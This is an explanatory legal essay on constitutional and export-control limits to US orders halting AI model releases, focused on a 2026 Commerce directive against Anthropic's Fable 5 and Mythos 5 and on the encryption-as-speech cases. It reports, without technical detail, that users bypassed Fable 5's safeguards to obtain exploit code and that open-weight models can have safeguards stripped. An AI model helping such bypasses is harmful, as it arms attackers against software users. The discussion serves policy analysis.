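# Constitutional obstacles to US government orders halting an AI model's release

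## What a halt order is and which constitutional rules apply

A halt order is any government order that forbids the release of an AI model or requires its withdrawal. Under the US Constitution, an official needs a source of legal power before giving one. The First Amendment protects speech, which may include some of what AI developers make and publish. The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away liberty or property, and payment when it takes private property for public use. How strongly each rule limits an order depends on exactly what the order forbids, so it helps to start with how developers release models.

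### Weights, open release and hosted access

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The output depends on the model weights, a very long series of numbers whose values the developer sets by training the model on huge numbers of examples. The weights and the model's architecture together make up the working model, so anyone who has both can run it.

Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Users can then train the model further on their own data, and some will strip out its safeguards, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, warned in 2024. The developer cannot see what users do with the model or take the weights back. Removing the file from a download site achieves little once copies exist. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through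 BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send it requests. The customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. This point is important in the 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The developer can monitor use, turn a customer away or switch the model off. There are arrangements in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers.

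### Four kinds of order

A ban on publishing weights has to come early, because once the weights are out, an order against the developer reaches only one of many holders. NTIA therefore expected restrictions to work best on unreleased models. In July 2024, however, the agency advised the government to monitor risks but not to restrict the open weights of existing systems (NTIA 2024).

A suspension of hosted access can come at any time and takes effect at once, because the developer still controls access to the model. The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 had the effect of a suspension, since it led the developer Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all users. The government can lift a suspension as quickly as it imposed it.

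A ban on publishing research restricts a paper or a conference talk, not a model's release. It belongs with the other orders because officials might use it to keep anyone from building the next model, and because it restricts speech more plainly than the other orders do. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares such a ban to the Atomic Energy Act, which makes certain nuclear research secret from the moment of its creation, even when the researcher has no connection to the government.

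The fourth kind is a licensing scheme, under which a developer may release a model only with official permission. This reverses the default, because the developer cannot release the model if the agency does nothing. Mark and Scher base their version on aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear reactor licensing. The developer would have to demonstrate safety through testing and analysis, and the government could require permission to train a model, publish its weights or offer hosted access. The kinds can overlap, since an agency can suspend hosted access by announcing that one company now needs a licence to continue.

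### Only government action counts

Under the state action doctrine, the Constitution restrains government, not private firms. A developer that decides for its own reasons to hold back a model, keep its weights private or stop serving some country raises none of the constitutional questions below. Its customers may lose as much as they would under a halt order, and they may have contract claims, but they have no constitutional claim against the company.

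A federal statute, an informal policy or a single act of enforcement can violate the First Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for lawmakers. The difficult cases are those in which it is unclear whether an action was governmental or private. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether a public official who blocked a citizen on Facebook had acted as an official or as a private person. Officials also cannot avoid the First Amendment by pressuring a company to suppress speech for them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court let the NRA proceed with a lawsuit alleging that a state official had coerced regulated businesses into dropping it as a customer because of its advocacy. A developer's decision to withdraw a model can therefore still raise a constitutional question if the government threatened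 the developer, even if the developer calls the withdrawal voluntary.

### The questions a court asks

Judges tend to ask first whether Congress or the Constitution authorised the official to give the order. If neither did, the order is invalid and the court does not need to consider free speech. Courts generally prefer to decide on that narrower ground when it is available. Much of the early argument over the June 2026 directive was about legal authority, and depended on whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an "export".

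The next question is whether the order restricts speech. If a court decides that it doesn't, the First Amendment doesn't apply. The legal concept of speech is broad. The Congressional Research Service counts writing, photographs, films and video games, the acts of creating and distributing them, and conduct that plainly carries a message, such as burning a flag in protest. Ordinary conduct is not speech. The Supreme Court once allowed officials to enforce a general public health law against a building even though the occupants sold books there. A few long-established categories of speech, including fraud and defamation, also get little or no protection. Where AI belongs is unsettled. As of September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote, the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether software is speech, or on the output of language models.

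If the order does restrict speech, the court asks whether it is a prior restraint, meaning an order or licensing rule that forbids expression before it takes place rather than penalizing it afterwards. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints. The question is hard to avoid because most halt orders are meant to stop a release that has not yet happened.

The two remaining questions do not depend on speech. The first is whether the government gave the developer fair notice and a chance to answer, as due process requires. The second is whether the order amounts to a taking of property, for which the government owes payment. A developer that wins on the takings question receives money, but the order stays in force. Winning on any of the other questions can lift the order, at least until the government fixes the defect, so a challenger will usually raise several of them together.

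### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

When the government restricts protected speech, courts consider how important its aim is and how closely the restriction fits that aim. They apply this test with varying strictness, and lawyers call the degrees of strictness "levels of scrutiny". The Supreme Court majority restated the main levels in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about age checks on pornographic websites.

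Strict scrutiny applies to rules that single out speech for what it communicates. The government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The standard example is a sign rule in Gilbert, Arizona, which limited a church's signs directing people to its services to six square feet and allowed them only from 12 hours before a service until one hour after it. Political and ideological signs faced far lighter limits. The town cited its appearance and traffic safety, but all nine Supreme Court justices voted to strike the rule down in 2015. The Free Speech Center's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* explains why the town's reasons failed: every kind of sign adds clutter and distracts drivers, and the town had no reason to think that directions to a church were worse than a political slogan.

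Intermediate scrutiny applies to most rules that restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its content. The government's interest need only be important, and the rule may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. New York City met this test in 1989. After neighbours complained about noise from a bandshell in Central Park, the city required performers to use the city's sound equipment and technician, and a group called Rock Against Racism sued. The Supreme Court sided with the city by six votes to three, as the law professor David Hudson recounts in the Free Speech Center's *Ward v. Rock against Racism*. The Court held that music is protected expression, but that the city wanted to control the volume, not the message, and did not have to use the least restrictive method.

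Rational-basis review is less demanding than both tests and requires only some reasonable ground for the rule. Courts use it when no protected speech is at stake, and the government nearly always passes.

Commentators disagree about which constitutional test a halt order would face. In The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* (2025), the computer scientist Jeremy Straub argues that most limits on AI use are content-based. He cites an older Supreme Court opinion that forbids the government to restrict expression because of "its message, its ideas, its subject matter, or its content". On his reading, a rule that changes the content of what someone produces is suspect even if the underlying idea survives. His argument relies heavily on that one sentence, and it helps a developer only if the order is aimed at what a model says. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions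 on dangerous models, think a licensing scheme would probably contain both content-based and content-neutral rules. A test for whether a model seeks power seems neutral to them, while a filter against instructions for biological weapons depends on content. They add that courts have often upheld software regulation by treating it as neutral, but they advise lawmakers to prepare for the stricter test that applies to content-based rules.

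The government cannot decide which constitutional rules apply to a halt order by choosing what to call it. Colorado had described its ban on conversion therapy as a regulation of professional conduct, but in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) the Supreme Court rejected that label for a counsellor who only talked with her clients. The deciding question was whether the law restricted speech in her case.

The Congressional Research Service lists national security among the interests the Court has accepted as compelling, so a dispute over a halt order would probably be about the government's evidence and whether the order is narrow enough. Officials would have to point to a real problem, not a conjectural one. Under strict scrutiny, they would also have to explain why a less restrictive measure would not work. That is harder for hosted access, because the developer could block certain answers or customers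 and leave the rest of the service running. The developer has no such controls over published weights, so a ban is easier to defend.

### Injunctions, mootness and precedent

Because a halt order takes effect immediately and a lawsuit can last for years, a developer would start by asking for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while the case continues. The judge mainly considers whether the developer is likely to win, and also weighs the harm of waiting for a final ruling. The judge is predicting the outcome, and a higher court may disagree.

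The age-check case shows how much the level of scrutiny can matter at this stage. A district judge in Texas applied strict scrutiny and granted an injunction. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and cancelled it. The Supreme Court said that both had used the wrong test, applied intermediate scrutiny, and let the law stand. In *Chiles*, the counsellor asked for an injunction and lost in two courts before the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. The litigation took more than three years, which is longer than most AI models stay in use.

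A case can also end before the courts resolve the constitutional question. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and a case becomes moot when nothing remains for the judge to order. In 1979 the government persuaded a district judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. Then a newspaper published much the same material, and the government dropped the case before any higher court had reviewed the ruling. Challenges to short suspensions of AI models could end the same way. According to speechmap's blog post *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, Fable 5 came back online on July 1, 2026, after nineteen days; one challenger had filed suit only eight days before. Mootness has exceptions, for instance where the government has stopped voluntarily and could easily start again.

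How far a ruling reaches depends on which court made it. A district court's decision settles the dispute between the parties, and other judges may find it persuasive but need not follow it. A federal appeals court's decision binds the district courts in its circuit, usually a group of states. Only the Supreme Court's rulings on federal law bind every court in the country. Some of the decisions closest to AI do not bind other courts. The *Progressive* ruling came from one district judge, and Mark and Scher point out that *Bernstein*, a 1999 appeals court decision in favour of a programmer who wanted to publish encryption software, is not binding precedent either.

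Appeals courts can reach opposite conclusions about the same right, and the Supreme Court often takes a case for that reason. It took *Chiles* because the circuits had split over whether laws like Colorado's restrict speech or professional conduct. Until the Court ruled, a counsellor in Florida had stronger First Amendment protection than one in Colorado. Developers' protection against a halt order could likewise differ by state.

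## The June 2026 directive and the limits of executive power

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which the company considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

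At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy seen by Bloomberg. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, although the order did not forbid them to use the models. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion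 LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, and he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again, but the restriction on Fable 5 stayed, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government lifted controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1, while Anthropic continued to discuss with officials which other partners should get Mythos 5.

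### The dispute over the safeguards

The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) summarises it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In this account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, showed that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort. Sacks compared what users could get through the bypass to a working cyber weapon.

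Anthropic agreed that Amazon's researchers had found a bypass but called it narrow. On June 12 the company described only a few minor, already known flaws. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had by then tested eight other models, some much less capable, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

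Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to downplay the bypass. Still, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The technical dispute has limited bearing on legal authority, because a grave risk does not give an official a power that Congress withheld. If Congress did leave the judgment to Commerce, a court is unlikely to second-guess how serious the bypass was.

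### The letter's legal basis

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the statute through the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick relied on one provision of the statute and one of the regulations.

The statutory provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

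Lawyers call such a notice an is-informed letter. In it, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new rule. Commerce has sent many of these letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, those letters concerned specific customers and often came before a broader public rule. Lutnick's letter instead covered every foreign national in the world. Anthropic had to apply for a licence through the department's ordinary online portal to serve any of them, and the requirement had no end date.

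Both provisions fit this order badly. The regulation concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but Lutnick used it against Canadian programmers and a British government laboratory. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. Commerce could reply that a hostile agency can open an account through a front company in a friendly country. That might justify controls outside China and Russia, but it hardly explains why Anthropic's own foreign engineers had to lose access.

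The statutory provision imposes procedural duties. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that they read § 4817(b)(2)(B) as requiring before the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked about the evidence for a military-intelligence risk and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). If Congress made the process mandatory and Commerce skipped it, the control would be open to challenge even if Fable 5 is the kind of technology Congress meant to cover.

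Commerce could regulate releases to people inside the United States only as deemed exports. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A company that shows a restricted chip design to a Chinese engineer in California therefore needs the same licence as one that sends it to Shanghai.

Export law gives Commerce no general power over what Americans use at home. This helps to explain why officials treated the models as too dangerous for citizens of allied countries but safe for any American, a distinction Brown finds suspicious in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*. An official who wanted the models off the domestic market had no obvious statute to use, and ten days before the directive President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing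 of new AI models. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans under the directive.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The directive was lawful only if the models were items that export law covers, and only if letting someone use them counts as exporting them. Commerce had never taken either position before.

On whether the models are covered items, Mayer Brown points out that earlier controls applied to model weights, not models. The Biden administration put certain weights on the control list in January 2025, and Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify an item that required Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Harvard Law Review essay also raises an exception in § 734.7 for software already widely available.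 That exception would help the publisher of an open-weight model more than it would help Anthropic, which has sold access to Fable 5 widely but has never published its weights.

Whether access is an export depends on what the government wants to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes the weights, the dangerous answers a model might give, and access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to treat as an export, because handing them over transfers the technology. But they stay on the developer's servers when people use a hosted model. A control on weights alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, and it might have shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. To restrict public use of the model, Commerce had to treat access itself as an export.

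BIS had long taken the opposite view of cloud services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, it said that remote use of software was not an export as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on that position for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the underlying technology. The mere possibility of access is not a release, and a brief look at an item may not be one either. Since users of a hosted model never see its weights or source code, the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release.

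Commerce would most likely reply that a foreign rival does not need the model's weights, because it can get much of their value through distillation. This involves sending the model an enormous number of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this to its models.

The regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. An engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source from the object code, yet BIS left object code out of the deemed-export rule. If providing a copy of a program is not a release merely because the recipient might reconstruct the source, it is hard to see why providing access to a model should be one because the user might distill it,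 when the user does not even get a copy. Commerce could still argue that distillation is cheaper or more effective than reverse engineering, but it would have to support that factual claim. Even then, the argument would better justify limits on customers who send suspicious volumes of queries than a ban on a Canadian developer's first prompt.

A different theory treats the model's answers as the exports. Some answers might contain information necessary to build or use controlled tools for cyberattacks, and the developer plainly releases those answers to the user. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. The theory avoids the problem of what counts as a release, but it covers only dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted whole models. Commerce would have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers, which makes the dispute over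 the bypass legally important. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers nobody has yet asked for are, at most, potential access to technology.

Commerce could also ask judges to defer to its reading of its own regulation. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), judges defer only when the regulation is genuinely ambiguous, and seldom when the agency's new reading surprises people who relied on the old one. Judges have owed agencies no such deference on the meaning of the statute since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

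Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order and before its text was public, called the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that remote use is an export. Mayer Brown calls the theory novel. Under the rules in force in June 2026, Commerce had a good claim to control the model's weights but a weak one to control its ordinary use.

### Why missing authority is a constitutional defect

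In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops, so he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman claimed this power as President and commander in chief, not under a statute. The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the President's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither supported this order. He reasoned that Truman had in effect made a law, which is Congress's job.

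Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson wrote that a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action and uncertain when Congress has been silent. It is weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, because he then has only the power the Constitution gives him alone. Several justices thought Truman was in this weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving the President power to seize plants in labour disputes.

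Commerce would place its directive in Jackson's strongest category, since ECRA authorises export controls. That argument holds only if hosted access is an export. Without the statute, the government would have to show that the President may restrict a commercial service for national security reasons on his own authority. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, and Truman's appeal to wartime necessity was at least as urgent as Lutnick's.

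The government would certainly raise *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, in which the Supreme Court held that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The Court distinguished *Youngstown* because Truman had claimed no statutory authority at all. Lutnick, by contrast, cited a statute and a regulation. A judge might therefore treat a mistake about the word "release" as an ordinary legal error, even though such errors matter because of the separation of powers. Whether the error is ordinary or constitutional affects how closely a court may examine an export order.

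### Emergency economic powers

If ECRA does not reach hosted models, the government might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). After declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat, the President may use IEEPA to block many kinds of dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department runs most US sanctions under IEEPA, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. Commerce might cite those sanctions as proof that the government can restrict online access, but the Treasury's power over "transactions" comes from IEEPA, which does not mean Commerce can read the same power into "release" under a different law.

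IEEPA also contains a limit that ECRA lacks. The Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" in any format or medium of transmission. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption when they blocked Commerce Department restrictions on the video-sharing app TikTok.

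A model's written answers look much like informational materials. The model itself is harder to classify because users value it for what it can do as well as for what it tells them. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the argument available for both. The government could reply that Congress excluded certain items under national security export controls from the exemption, in language that predates ECRA. No court has decided how the exemption or this exclusion applies to AI.

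The Supreme Court took a narrow view of IEEPA in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world under a clause that lets the President "regulate" importation. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the clause does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency or President to have clear authorisation from Congress before exercising a power of vast economic or political importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

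A developer could similarly argue that a word as modest as "release" in ECRA cannot give one department control over the whole world's access to advanced AI. The parallel is limited because tariffs are taxes, and the power to tax belongs to Congress, whereas ECRA expressly allows Commerce to prohibit exports, as IEEPA does for the President. The dispute over Fable 5 is therefore about how far Commerce's power extends. *Learning Resources* makes it harder for the government to win by invoking an emergency, but it does not define "export".

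### What Congress has done since

Before the directive, Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to cover foreign persons who use a controlled item over a network. Its Senate sponsors introduced their version in December 2025, explaining that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had still not passed it by mid-November, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. No federal statute yet gives an agency express power to block the release of an AI model.

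Challengers treat the bill as an admission that Commerce lacks the power it used. The bill is useful evidence, but weaker than the history in *Youngstown*, where Congress had decided in 1947 not to give the President the power he later claimed. Here, one chamber has voted to grant a power and the other has not voted. Legislators also sometimes pass a bill to clarify what the law already means.

The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines "remote access" as access to an item already subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA. If the bill became law, Commerce would no longer have to prove that answering a prompt is a release, but it would still have to show that the model is a covered item.

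Meanwhile, a Commerce rule on remote access to computing power took effect on November 19, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule controls how owners may use their chips, which are physical products that Commerce has clear power to regulate, so the department did not need to claim that renting out computing power is itself an export. Commerce has no such physical product to regulate when a developer serves its model from a data centre in Virginia.

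### Why export orders are hard to challenge in court

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, lacks evidence or skipped a required procedure. In 50 U.S.C. § 4821, Congress exempted Commerce's work under ECRA from most of the APA, including its provisions on public rulemaking and judicial review. A developer therefore cannot simply argue that Lutnick gave no reasons or misjudged the bypass, though those might be its best arguments in an ordinary case.

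Even if a statute rules out review under the APA, a developer could still argue that a halt order violated the First or Fifth Amendment. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims despite such a statute, because Congress had not made clear that it meant to bar them from court.

Courts still hear claims that an agency acted entirely outside its powers, called *ultra vires* claims, but these are difficult to win. A challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared a claim of this kind to a Hail Mary pass, the desperate long throw at the end of a football game. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued after Commerce restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour, arguing that ECRA did not allow restrictions for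 human rights reasons. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to block the restriction.

Under that standard, Commerce needs only a reading of "export" that is not plainly wrong, even if it is not the best one. This is why *Dalton* matters. If a judge accepts that an order without statutory authority violates the separation of powers, as in *Youngstown*, the developer has a constitutional claim and does not have to meet the *Changji Esquel* test. If the judge treats the order as only a misreading of ECRA, the developer could lose even with the better legal argument.

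### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known lawsuit against the directive came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes software to help lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had built its platform on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued in the federal district court in Washington, DC, asking the judge to cancel the directive and announcing that it would seek a preliminary injunction. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web, because it could not win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension. Anthropic did not join the suit and, when reporters asked about it, repeated that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

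According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA and had violated the APA. It also argued that the models' output was informational material. The exemption in § 4821 was an obstacle to the APA claim. The informational-material argument relied on the Berman Amendment, which limits IEEPA, but Lutnick had not cited IEEPA. Legion's best argument was that using a hosted model is not an export under ECRA. But *Changji Esquel* binds the court where Legion sued, so Legion would have had to show that Commerce's reading was plainly wrong.

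The judge never ruled on any of this, or on whether the case was moot, because the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued and the company dropped the case. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Commerce has no ruling against it and could send another developer the same kind of letter.

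## When computer code counts as speech

The lawsuit over the June 2026 directive ended without a ruling on whether an order against an AI model restricts speech. Courts have faced a similar question about ordinary software since the 1990s, when it first arose over export controls. The government then treated encryption software, which scrambles a message so only someone with the right key can read it, as a munition. Officials feared that foreign governments and terrorists would use it to hide their communications. Sending the software abroad required a licence, and from late 1996 the rules expressly counted posting it on the internet as an export.

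### The encryption lawsuits

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption methods. Officials said he did not. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same code, and they classed it as a defence article, on the same list as tanks and radar systems. He sued, and in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government.

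Richey assumed without deciding that the First Amendment covered the code and the programmers' comments on the diskette, though he remarked in a footnote that source code is merely a means of commanding a computer. He focused on the government's motive. Officials wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from encoding their messages and did not object to any idea on the diskette. He therefore applied the intermediate test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards even though O'Brien had burned his as a protest.

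Karn objected that the control achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the same code from the book or the internet. Richey declined to look into this, since he thought assessing the danger was a foreign policy judgment for the President. He also thought it rational to control the diskette and not the book, because Karn had conceded that encrypting something with the printed code took more time and effort.

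No appeals court approved this reasoning. In *Karn v. US Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without reaching the constitutional issues, because the President had just moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department. In February 1999, a new trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered a hearing that Richey had thought unnecessary, on whether the diskette and the book really differed for someone trying to make a working encryption program.

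Daniel Bernstein had more success, though only temporarily. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a mathematical paper, source code and plain English instructions. The State Department at first told him he needed a licence to publish any of them. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him by two votes to one.

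Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) relies on evidence that cryptographers write source code for one another because English and general mathematics leave out details on which a method's security depends, and because a colleague can compile the code and try to break it. Fletcher compared source code to a mathematician's equations or an economist's graphs. Bernstein's encryption program, Snuffle, took up less than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything without a common routine called a hash function, which he had left out. He was also making a political point, because officials controlled encryption programs but not hash functions, and he wanted to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into an encryption program.

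The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot run source code until another program has translated it. More importantly, she rejected the idea that even slight functionality removes the protection an expressive text would otherwise have. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not give officials the power to license speech.

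She also rejected the idea that an export rule doesn't restrict free speech if it only cuts off foreigners. The right belonged to Bernstein as the speaker, wherever his audience was. A developer could make the same argument against a directive that, like Lutnick's, restricts only foreign nationals, if what the developer supplies is speech.

In dissent, Judge T.G. Nelson agreed that academics sometimes use source code to express ideas, but argued that most people who obtain encryption code cannot read it and only want to keep their messages secret. He saw exporting the code mainly as supplying a tool. Fletcher answered that the government had produced no evidence that programmers rarely use code expressively, while Bernstein had produced a good deal of evidence to the contrary.

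Her ruling was still narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she left open whether object code, the version a computer runs, is ever expressive. Bernstein won because the licensing rules gave officials unlimited discretion over scientific publication and lacked procedural safeguards.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but told him that an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled software. He lost in the district court but won on appeal in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), where the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most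 people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

Martin thought judges should consider the practical power of encryption code at a later stage, when they ask whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate the code. Under intermediate scrutiny, officials would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them. Martin did not apply that test because Commerce had amended its rules after the court heard argument. He sent the case back for the district judge to consider the new version.

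### Why *Bernstein* binds no one

Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. A majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and on September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The larger panel would normally have issued a new opinion, but in January 2000 Commerce relaxed the encryption rules, and people needed only to notify the government before posting publicly available source code. The rehearing then became moot, as Judge Krause recounts in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for printing guns.

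The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion has no force as precedent, even in the Ninth Circuit, which issued it. Anthropic and OpenAI, both headquartered in San Francisco, therefore could not cite it as binding in their home circuit. Other judges may still borrow its reasoning, and Krause calls it illuminating. *Junger* is still binding, but only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Whatever Commerce's motive for relaxing the rules, the government gave up a control and avoided a final ruling against it. Legion LegalTech's suit over Fable 5 ended in much the same way.

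### Code that people read and code that machines run

Bernstein and Junger wanted other people to read their code. Most software goes to customers who never see the code and only want it to do something, and courts have been much less willing to give the people who supply it First Amendment protection.

The clearest example is the Second Circuit's *Commodity Futures Trading Comm'n v. Vartuli* (2000). Anthony Vartuli's company sold a currency trading system called Recurrence, first as a book and later as software, according to Stavin's summary, *CFTC v. Vartuli*. Customers entered market prices, and the program signaled when they should buy or sell futures contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates those markets, said Vartuli was acting as a trading adviser and had to register. Vartuli objected that the government cannot require people to register before they speak.

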